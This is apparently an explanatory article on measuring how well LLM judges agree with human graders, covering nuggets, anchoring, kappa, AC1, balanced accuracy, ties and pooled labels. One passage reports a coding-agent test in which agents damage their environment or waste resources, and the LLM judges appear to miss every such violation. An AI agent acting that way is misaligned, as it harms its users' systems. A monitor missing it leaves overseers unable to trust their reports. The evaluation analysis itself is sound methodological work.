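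The pieces of information are called nuggets. In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads answers from several AI systems in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. For a question about the rising demand for avocados, the expert might highlight a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and add a note that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. An LLM turns this into a question that can be used to check any answer, roughly "How has demand for avocados contributed to crime in Mexico?", and the expert can edit it. The expert also marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.

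Before saving the nugget, the expert can see which answers the judge marks as containing it, with quotations. If the judge finds it in every answer or in none, the expert can reword it. The judge then checks every answer for every nugget, and the tool ranks the systems by how well their answers cover the nuggets. The LLM isn't allowed to propose nuggets, so each criterion comes from something a person highlighted or wrote.

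The evidence for this method is mostly indirect. Information retrieval researchers have used nuggets for over two decades, originally with people doing the matching, so the format is well tried. The experiments on anchoring give a reason to have people act before the AI does. In Shankar and colleagues' test on product descriptions, checks also caught more bad outputs when a person chose the criteria. But Dietz reports no user study, and none of these results shows that experts who write nuggets produce better evaluations than experts who rate blind.

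The AI can influence the expert even here. An expert who sees the judge's matches before saving a nugget may reword it to suit the judge. And an expert who finds nuggets by reading AI answers can easily miss something that all the answers left out.

For the shop, the main drawback of nuggets is that each list works for only one question. A hundred customers with different problems would need a hundred lists, and Ruth could grade the replies faster herself. Nuggets make more sense if the team wants to compare five versions of the chatbot on the same 20 questions. For the customer returning a coat from the sale, Ruth could write that the reply must mention store credit, and the judge would look for this in all five replies, including the ones that confidently promise a full refund. Someone would still have to check a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts to find out how often the judge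 misses a nugget or reports one that isn't there.

### What blind raters lose

People who rate before seeing the judge's verdict give up help that could make them more accurate. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people without AI chose the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the AI's suggestion at once. In the cell-image study, when 60% of the cells were light and the advice was right, people with advice made errors on 3% to 5% of the images, compared with 13% for people without it.

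Suggestions can also direct raters' attention to the right places. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked the errors in German translations and then scored each translation. Some started with no marks, while others started with GPT-4's marks, which they could delete, move or add to. With GPT-4's marks, the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because GPT-4 had supplied so many of them. The time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52. The translators' scores also agreed more closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.38, although the shared marks probably explain part of this.

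To test for over-reliance, the researchers put nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. Translators who had GPT-4's marks found it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those who worked alone. But they gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without AI.

Some teams find that blind rating isn't worth the time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people corrected an LLM's labels for the emotions in 40 texts, and agreed with the LLM and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled blind, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers showed them the LLM's labels for the remaining 160 texts. With two raters and so few texts, this is weak evidence that anchoring was harmless.

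### Measuring the judge or helping the rater

The two sides disagree partly because they want grades for different purposes. If the team wants to know how good the judge is, it needs grades that the judge hasn't influenced, even if some are wrong. If it wants the best grade for a particular reply, it should give Ruth whatever help makes her more accurate, even if that help comes from the judge. Zouhar and colleagues draw the same distinction. They recommend GPT-4's marks for comparing translation systems more cheaply, but warn against using the resulting labels to evaluate automatic metrics, because the labels are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks. They also note that GPT-4's own translations ranked first in their assisted ratings, so even a comparison of systems may need blind ratings when the judge is related to one of them.

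A team can measure the judge with people's initial grades, then show them the verdict and use their revised grades as the final ones. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying speakers' characteristics from text, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own. An expert then reviewed items chosen mainly for disagreement and found that the model had sometimes been right. For example, people had missed the label "vegetarian" on an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" However, Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that people may also abandon correct first answers, which is a risk for the final grades. A tool could limit this by showing the evidence, such as the refund policy, without the verdict.

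The second look can bring the bias back if the team then recalculates agreement. Suppose Ruth grades 100 replies blind and agrees with the judge on 85. She reviews the 15 disagreements and changes 5 of her grades to match the judge's, so agreement rises to 90%. Agreement couldn't have fallen, because she didn't recheck the 85 replies where she and the judge agreed, though both may have been wrong about some of them. To correct the grades more fairly, the team could give Dev the 15 disagreements mixed with some of the agreements, without showing him Ruth's or the judge's grades. The judge shouldn't see their grades either, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise an LLM judge's independence.

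## What an agreement figure means after chance, ties and rare labels

Suppose Ruth grades 100 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agrees with her on 85. The judge may be good at telling right answers about refunds from wrong ones, but if Ruth graded 85 of the replies as good, it could have agreed with her just as often by passing all 100. Supporters and critics of human agreement as a standard both use figures like this as evidence, and the same judge's figure can be high or low depending on how researchers calculate it.

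### Testing 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, argue that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 models, from small ones such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human votes), JudgeBench (350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer). The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the results may understate what some models can do.

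| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw agreement** | 79–85% | 65–96% | 83–96% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.38–0.51 | 0.27–0.88 | 0.62–0.90 |
| **Average gap between them** | 39 points | 24 points | 10 points |

The headline result is that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for MT-Bench's three verdicts (A, B or a tie). But kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.775. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which is impossible if people use the three labels about equally.

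A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The researchers calculate raw agreement only on pairs where the person picked a winner, but kappa seems to also include ties.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Judge declares a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person picks A** | 34 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| **Person picks B** | 5 | 34 | 1 | 40 |
| **Person declares a tie** | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
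| **Total** | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

The person picked a winner in 80 of the 100 pairs, and the judge agreed on 68 of those, or 85%. Over all 100 pairs, they agreed on 70. Chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.39, so kappa is 0.51. The 85% and 0.51 are almost exactly the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench (84.9% and 0.511). On the 80 pairs alone, kappa would be 0.71. Correcting for chance therefore lowers the figure by 14 points, and including the ties lowers it by another 20.

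The other two benchmarks support this explanation because they have no tie labels. When chance agreement is one half, the gap between agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. For example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

| | Average agreement | Gap from chance alone | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| **JudgeBench** | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
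| **RewardBench** | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench but less than half of it on MT-Bench. The original MT-Bench results are consistent with this. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, and 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. Teams should report kappa beside raw agreement, as Norman and colleagues recommend, but both figures need to cover the same items.

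### Ties

Counting ties can change an agreement figure a great deal. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight models each judge about 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The models agreed with the human votes 44% to 49% of the time when ties counted, but 72% to 78% when both the model and the human picked a winner.

Leaving out ties removes many of the hardest comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that visitors to Chatbot Arena declared more ties when two models were closely matched, with a median tie rate of 21% in the closest match-ups. A team choosing between two similar versions of a chatbot therefore learns little from an agreement rate that excludes ties.

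A judge may declare a tie because two answers are equally good or because it missed a difference between them. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested judges that gave too much credit to answers with citations. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two people both preferred the more complete answer in 91 pairs. When given stricter instructions to ignore citations, the judges stopped choosing the worse answer but declared ties on many pairs where people saw a clear difference. Removing the citations before asking for a comparison largely solved this.

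A coarse scale can also create ties. One judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. The researchers then asked the judge to compare pairs of responses directly, including 3,662 pairs that had tied although one response was better. The judge picked a winner in 98% of those pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

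A sensible report gives agreement both with and without ties, along with how often each rater declares a tie. *MindTailor* (2026), which compares systems for emotional support, reports that its LLM judges agreed with each other on 66% to 76% of items when ties were included and 82% to 91% when they were excluded. A reader who saw only the higher range would think the judges agreed much more often than they did.

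### Rankings and repeated verdicts

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. On MT-Bench, the kappas of the judges ranked 5th to 17th differ by at most 0.035, so sampling error alone could reorder many of them. On JudgeBench, however, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and MiniMax's was 0.72, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

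OpenAI's models show the same contrast. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly identical kappas of 0.45 to 0.46. On JudgeBench, they score 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. The newer models were better at recognising correct answers, but their agreement with people's preferences was almost unchanged. Results like JudgeBench's matter more to the shop, because questions about its refund policy have right answers.

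Norman and colleagues found that two judges were extremely consistent but clearly biased towards one position. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988, which means that they almost always repeated their verdicts when given the same pair again. But when shown each pair in both orders, Qwen favoured one position in 69% of its verdicts and Gemini in about 63%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. The researchers had set the models to their least random setting, so they were likely to repeat their verdicts, including mistaken ones.

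Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and answer length. They infer that the old bias towards long answers has shrunk, at least with their prompt. The correlation looks suspiciously low, though, because simple features such as length and formatting predict about two-thirds of human votes on MT-Bench, and a judge that agrees with people would probably show some of the same pattern.

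The researchers recommend a minimum set of checks before using a judge. A team should use kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as its main figure, show pairs in both orders, and run each evaluation at least three times. It should also use at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, the team should confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable. Swapping the order is easy and would have exposed both biased judges. Using kappa as the main figure is harder to defend when failures are rare.

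### Rare failures

Suppose the chatbot has improved, and Ruth fails 5 of the next 100 replies. The judge also fails 5, but only 2 of those are replies Ruth failed, so they agree on 94. Two raters who each failed 5% of replies independently would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

Kappa penalizes disagreement heavily here because chance agreement is already so high. In the extreme case, where the label never varies, kappa is useless. This happens in RewardBench's usual setup, which puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge's agreement rate then equals how often it picks the first answer, and chance agreement is the same, so every judge has a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues expected this to spoil their results, but shuffling the answers solved the problem.

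Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels,

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' failure rates. In the example, π is 0.05 and p_e is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. The idea is that raters guess only on difficult items, and that if nearly all their labels are the same they probably didn't guess often. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes AC1's estimate of chance as independent of the label frequencies, but the formula shows that it falls as one label becomes rarer, while kappa's rises. Another alternative, called PABAK, always sets chance agreement at one half for two labels, which gives 0.88 here.

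*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 to compare GPT-4o with people who graded search results. In groups of results where nearly all the labels were the same, kappa fell towards zero and AC1 didn't. That makes AC1 easier to read, but AC1 can also be high for a useless judge. In this table, Ruth has marked 5 of 100 replies as fails, and three judges grade the same replies.

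| | Judge in the example | Judge that passes everything | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad replies caught** | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **Good replies failed** | 3 of 95 | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| **Agreement rate** | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| **Kappa** | 0.37 | 0 | 0.64 |
| **AC1** | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

AC1 is highest for the judge that passes everything, so a team that uses it should at least report how many failures the judge misses. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which tests models that screen research papers, uses AC1 but also reports the share of relevant studies that each model wrongly excludes.

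A low kappa may reflect more than the rarity of a label. On 200 logs from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the test of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people 98% of the time both on whether an agent had damaged its environment and on whether it had wasted resources. Its kappa was −0.01 on both questions, which the researchers attribute mostly to the rarity of these violations.

The counts suggest a more worrying explanation, that Claude missed every violation the people found. At 98% agreement on 200 logs, there are only four disagreements. With so few, kappa can be negative only if the people found at least one violation of each kind and the judge flagged none of the same logs. The same reasoning applies to Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers' main judge, which agreed with people 92.5% and 93.5% of the time on these questions. There were too few violations to show how well either judge finds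 them, but the high agreement rates are no evidence that either can find any. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha on skewed safety labels, so readers can at least see the discrepancy.

### Balanced accuracy

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring a judge separately on bad and good items. Sensitivity, like EvalGen's coverage, is the share of bad replies that the judge fails, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Balanced accuracy is their average. On Ruth's first 100 replies, sensitivity was 0.86 and specificity 0.84, so balanced accuracy was 0.85.

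Their main argument is about comparing AI systems. Let x be the share of a chatbot's replies that are really bad. The judge will report a share of

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

If two chatbots' true failure rates differ by Δx, the judge's figures will differ by

Δy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δx

The part in brackets is called Youden's J, and it ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy. The judge that caught 2 of 5 bad replies has a J of 0.37. If one chatbot fails on 10% of questions and another on 20%, this judge will report a difference of only 3.7 percentage points. A judge that passes everything has a J of 0 and will report no difference.

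Balanced accuracy also doesn't depend on how common failures are, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In Ruth's first 100 replies, 49% were bad. If only 5% were bad and the judge had the same error rates, balanced accuracy would still be 0.85 and raw agreement would hardly change, but kappa would drop from 0.70 to 0.30. Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is irrelevant if the human labels are correct, because the team then wants to know how accurate the judge is. This is a good argument when replies are checked against the refund policy, but a weaker one when the labels are matters of taste.

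In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 other responses. Another caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% versus 85%), while the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75). Collot and colleagues call the first judge better. But its 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

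They also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked AI models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for the F1 score. However, the researchers drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than a coin toss. Balanced accuracy's advantage could be smaller when every judge is reasonably good.

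J also does not account for noise. In another of their examples, one judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of other responses, while a second catches 20% and wrongly flags none. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy. But telling apart two models with violation rates of 15% and 25% would take about a quarter fewer responses with the second judge, because it adds no false alarms.

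Balanced accuracy also doesn't help Tom decide whether to believe a particular verdict. If 5% of replies are bad and the judge has the error rates above, it will fail about 192 of every 1,000 replies, and only 43 of those will be bad. A "fail" would be right 22% of the time, though balanced accuracy would still be 0.85.

### Scores on an ordered scale

If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements larger penalties:

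weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that distance. Suppose Ruth scores 100 replies, giving 25 of them a 1, 25 a 2, 25 a 3 and 25 a 4, and a judge scores every reply one point higher than she does.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Same score** | 0% |
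| **Correlation** | 1.00 |
| **Ordinary kappa** | −0.23 |
| **Kappa with linear weights** | 0.33 |
| **Kappa with quadratic weights** | 0.71 |
| **Alpha with squared penalties** | 0.67 |

Someone could describe this judge as perfect or as worse than chance, depending on the statistic. Correlation is unaffected by the judge's generosity. But if the shop treats a 4 as good enough, Ruth would accept 25 replies and the judge 50. The average difference is the most informative figure here. The judge scores one point higher than Ruth on average, and the team could remove the error by subtracting a point from its scores.

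Krippendorff's alpha is slightly lower than kappa with quadratic weights because it estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled scores, so it falls when they use the scale differently. The two are usually close. On MT-Bench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an alpha of 0.506 and a kappa of 0.511.

Weighted kappa can still be unreliable when nearly all scores are the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, found that it could swing widely and even become negative on such ratings. For those ratings, the researchers relied on AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales. On another measure, where the scores were well spread, linear kappa was 0.91, quadratic kappa was 0.85 and the correlation was 0.86, so the choice of statistic mattered much less.

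A similar problem affects rankings of AI models. Kargi and Salinas turned their judges' verdicts into Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The judges put 55 models in nearly the same order as human voters, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, although kappa on single comparisons was only 0.15 to 0.23. But they exaggerated the differences between strong and weak models, so their ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average. An error of 63 points would make one of two equal models look like a 59% favourite. Kargi and Salinas reduced the average error to 17.9 points by using how far apart a judge's two scores were, instead of just which was higher.

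### How many replies to grade

An agreement rate of 85% on 100 replies has a margin of error of about 7 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07

Halving the margin takes four times as many replies. Kappa is even less certain, and for Ruth's first 100 replies it was 0.70, give or take about 0.14. The formula also assumes that the replies are unrelated. MT-Bench has thousands of human votes but only 80 questions, so many votes share a question, and its results are less precise than they would be with the same number of unrelated votes.

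Rare failures make the problem much worse. A judge that catches 2 of 5 bad replies could plausibly have a true catch rate from 12% to 77%. To measure that rate to within 10 points, Ruth would need about 90 bad replies, and if 5% of replies are bad, she'd have to grade about 1,800 to find them. She could save time by grading a larger share of the replies the judge failed, as long as the team adjusts for this when it calculates the rates. She would still need to grade some of the replies the judge passed, because the failures it missed are among them.

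### Correcting the judge's average

Often the team mainly wants to know what share of all replies are good. A judge with known error rates can help even if its own figure is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an old formula from medical testing:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + share of bad replies failed − 1) / J

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 new replies. With its error rates from Ruth's first sample, the estimated true pass rate is (0.70 + 0.857 − 1) / 0.70, or about 80%. The estimate is higher than 70% because the formula corrects for the judge being too strict.

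Dividing by J also magnifies errors, so the correction is unreliable when a judge's J is near 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections can be unstable when the labelled sample is small. It also warns against reusing one model's correction for another, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. If the shop switches to a new chatbot, Ruth should grade some of its replies before the team corrects the average.

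Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, suggests an approach that doesn't require constant error rates. The judge grades everything, and a person grades a random sample. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

judge's average on all replies + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

If the judge's average score is 4.2 on 2,000 replies, and a human rater scores a random 100 of them 0.6 points lower on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 3.6. Because the sample is random, this estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, though a better judge makes it more precise.

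Kim also calculates how many human grades this can save. Let n* be the number of human grades the team would need without a judge, N the number of replies the judge grades, and R² the squared correlation between the human grades and the best prediction of them from the judge's. The number of human grades needed is then

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 replies, 65 human grades are enough. The number of human grades needed can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many replies the judge grades.

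The judge agreed with Ruth on 85% of her first 100 replies, with an R² of about 0.49. By the formula, it could reduce the number of human grades needed by at most about half. The judge that agreed with her on 94% but caught only 2 of 5 bad replies has an R² of about 0.14, so it could reduce the number by at most about 14%. To get these savings, the team has to use Ruth's sample to turn each verdict into a prediction of her grade, instead of using the verdict itself as the grade.

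A team can reduce human grading a little further by having people grade a larger share of the items on which the judge predicts human grades poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge grades 500 easy items (R² of 0.8) and 500 hard ones (0.3). The plan that needs the fewest human grades has people grade 33 easy items and 61 hard ones. Compared with sampling both kinds at the same rate, such plans needed up to 13% fewer human grades when the judge was much better on one kind, but only about 2% fewer when the difference was moderate.

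Kim's method assumes that the human grades are right. A team that overestimates R² from a small pilot will collect too few human grades. The method also improves only the estimate of the average, so Tom still has to decide whether to believe each verdict.

### What to show

The shop's display should start with the four counts in the table of Ruth's grades against the judge's, because anyone can work out the other figures from them. It should also keep its plausible ranges and, for pairwise comparisons, show how ties are counted. If Ruth graded extra replies of one kind, the display should adjust the rates to match the shop's ordinary mix of replies. Which of the other figures to put first depends on the decision.

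| Decision | Most useful figure |
|---|---|
| **Whether Tom should believe a "fail"** | Share of the judge's fails that Ruth confirms |
| **Whether anyone should recheck the passes** | Share of bad replies that the judge catches |
| **Whether a new chatbot is better than the old one** | Corrected failure rates, with their margins of error |
| **Whether the judge uses a scale as Ruth does** | Average difference and weighted kappa |
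| **Which judge to use** | Cost of each judge's misses and false alarms |

If the team can estimate what each kind of error costs, it hardly needs a coefficient. Say a missed bad reply costs the shop £20 and rechecking a good one costs £1. Per 100 replies, the judge that caught 2 of the 5 bad ones would then cost £63, the judge that passes everything £100, and the stricter judge £5. Ranking these judges by AC1 would give nearly the opposite order.

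Many teams can't estimate how much harm a judge's mistakes would do and will still want a single number. An experiment could help them choose one. Researchers could take a large set of human labels and a dozen real judges, use each coefficient to pick a judge based on a sample of 100 items, and compare how much harm the chosen judges' mistakes do on the rest. They would need to repeat this with common and rare failures and with different assumptions about that harm. Collot and colleagues' simulation is similar, but it uses invented judges and covers only one purpose, so it doesn't show that balanced accuracy is the best choice for a team like the shop's.

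## What to compare a judge with when people disagree

So far, Ruth's grades have mostly served as the correct ones. If Dev and Ines grade the same replies, some of their grades will differ from hers, and the team has to decide whose grades to use. Researchers usually combine everyone's ratings of an item into one pooled label by taking the majority vote or the median. They often then compare how closely the judge agrees with the pooled label to how closely people agree with each other, but the judge can score higher on this comparison even if it is a worse rater than the people.

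### The advantage of a pooled label

Suppose three people grade replies as pass or fail. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Their majority is right when at least two of them are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The majority does better than any one person because two people can outvote the third's mistake. Now add a judge that is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes of its own. It agrees with the majority on 73.8% of replies:

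0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

The judge seems almost six percentage points better than the people, though it is exactly as good as they are. A judge that was right only about 73% of the time would score 68%, the same as the people.

Adding raters makes this worse. With nine people of the same ability, the majority is right 98% of the time, and a judge that is right 69% of the time looks as accurate as one of them. So a team that pays for extra raters to get better labels will also make its judge look better than it is, unless it changes the comparison.

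One fair alternative is to compare the judge with individuals. The judge that is right 73% of the time agrees with any one person on 64% of replies, which is lower than the 68% on which two people agree. Another is to leave out each person in turn, as Calderon and colleagues do, and measure how well that person agrees with the pooled label of the others. The person and the judge are then both compared with a pooled label.

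Ruth, Dev and Ines all graded the same 100 replies, and any two of them agree 85% of the time on average. The judge agrees with an individual rater 80% of the time on average, which is 5 percentage points lower. It agrees with the majority grade 83% of the time, so comparing it with the majority makes the gap look like only 2 points.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) still makes the unfair comparison. It reports that a judge picking the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, and compares this with 56.0% agreement between pairs of people. The average size of the majority, which it reports as 65.2%, is a better baseline because it is roughly how often one person's vote matches the majority's. The judge still beats that baseline, but by about 7 points instead of 16.

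### Judging code

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) checked how often a fairer baseline changes the result. It reanalysed three studies in which people and LLM judges had rated software, using the best-performing judge from each.

| What people rated | Items | People per item | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries of code (adequacy, conciseness and fluency)** | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
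| **Programmers' notes on what they changed and why** | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| **Readability of code** | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

The summaries cover two programming languages, so there are nine comparisons in all. In two of them, the judge agreed with the pooled label more than people agreed with each other, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Judge and pooled label | People with each other | One person and the others' pooled label |
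|---|---|---|---|
| **Explaining why the code changed** | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| **Readability** | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judges were behind the matched baseline in the last column in all nine cases. In these two, the gap could be due to chance, so the reanalysis removes the evidence that the judges were better than people but doesn't prove that they were worse. In the other seven, the judges were clearly worse.

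He and colleagues then split the items by how much people disagreed. These are GPT-4's results on how well a note explains the reason for a change, a quality people rated from 0 to 4.

| People's ratings | Share of notes | Judge and pooled label | People with each other | One person and the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All the same** | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **One point apart** | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
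| **Two or more points apart** | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On the most disputed notes, GPT-4 seems far better than people against one baseline, but against another its lead shrinks and could easily be due to chance. When He and colleagues compared it with individual people on those notes, however, it kept a small but measurable lead.

Selecting only disputed items also creates a bias, however. Dev and Ines disagree on 18 of their 100 replies. They never agree with each other on those 18, but anyone else who grades the replies pass or fail must agree with exactly one of them on each reply. Ruth would therefore look like a much better grader than either of them, even if she graded by flipping a coin.

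This happened with the code summaries. Where all three people gave different scores for adequacy, their agreement was about zero even with the matched baseline, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for one language and 0.41 for the other. He and colleagues repeated the test with a person in the judge's place, counting a summary as disputed if the other two people disagreed. The person's agreement was higher than the other two's by 0.48 and 0.39, while GPT-4-turbo's was higher by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Higher agreement on disputed items is therefore poor evidence that a judge is better than people.

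Even when all three people gave a summary the same score for adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with them was only 0.63 and 0.68. Disagreement among people can't explain this, though some of it may come from a difference in how GPT-4-turbo uses the scale.

Newer models didn't fix this. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the pooled labels better than the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons, though they used prompts written for older models, which may have held them back. The main exceptions were two systems that combine several assessments from a smaller model. On readability, CodeVisionary, in which several agents score an item and then negotiate, reached 0.52, and SE-Jury reached 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a person. In a stricter version of the test, CodeVisionary's lead was statistically significant. But people hardly agreed about readability,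 so a judge could do well by giving scores near the middle of theirs.

For teams that need one number, He and colleagues propose a score that gives disputed items less weight. For each item, let D be the average distance between the judge's rating and people's ratings, and C the average distance between people's own ratings. Let R be the average distance between people's ratings and those of a random scorer that knows only how common each rating is. Then

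weight = R − C, or 0 if this is negative

score = sum of weight × (R − D) / sum of weight × (R − C)

A random scorer gets 0, and a judge that agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other gets 1. If ratings from 1 to 5 are equally common, an item that three people rate 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. GPT-4 scored 0.87 for why the code changed and 0.75 for what changed, while GPT-4-turbo scored between 0.29 and 0.66 on the summaries. The score is a sensible way to rank judges on clear cases, but it left out 4% to 34% of the items in each set.

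### Texts that are hard for everyone

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reach a more favourable conclusion without relying on pooled labels. They took 14 yes-or-no classification tasks from published political science and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and three people (the researchers themselves, all doctoral students) applied the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the people agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the people's alpha was 0.28, and those models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

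The models also matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about. On the more reliable tasks, they matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions, so a team shouldn't assume that the model is wrong whenever it differs from a person. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer rules, alpha among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models came close to that, though two weak ones did worse with the longer instructions.

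The human standard here was low. The three people had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, and the researchers say a trained team would probably have agreed more. On a task about emotive language, the three agreed no more than chance, so matching them there shows little about a model's ability. The low standard may partly explain why the models look better here than in the software studies. Models may also be better suited to sorting texts by a written rule than to rating quality on a five-point scale.

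Their practical advice is good either way. A team can improve the instructions by studying the texts on which several models disagree, though people should also read a random sample in case the models all make the same mistake. If some texts remain ambiguous, the team can report a range. For example, if 720 of 1,000 replies clearly pass, 180 clearly fail and 100 are ambiguous, the pass rate is between 72% and 82%.

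### Replies with more than one acceptable grade

Two different grades for the same reply can both be reasonable, even to the same person. This is called rating indeterminacy. Taking a majority vote assumes instead that a disputed reply has one right grade, which some people missed.

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a pair of boots at full price, and the chatbot says she has 30 days to return them for a full refund. This is true but omits that customers pay the return postage. The criterion is that the reply "answers the question and states the refund policy correctly". The reply passes if "correctly" means without errors, but fails if it means completely. Ruth, Dev and Ines would each accept either grade.

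Most rating tasks use forced choice, where each person must pick one grade. For example, Ruth and Dev might choose fail because they are cautious, while Ines chooses pass. The alternative is to let each person mark every grade they would accept. The marked grades are that person's response set.

| | Individual answers | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
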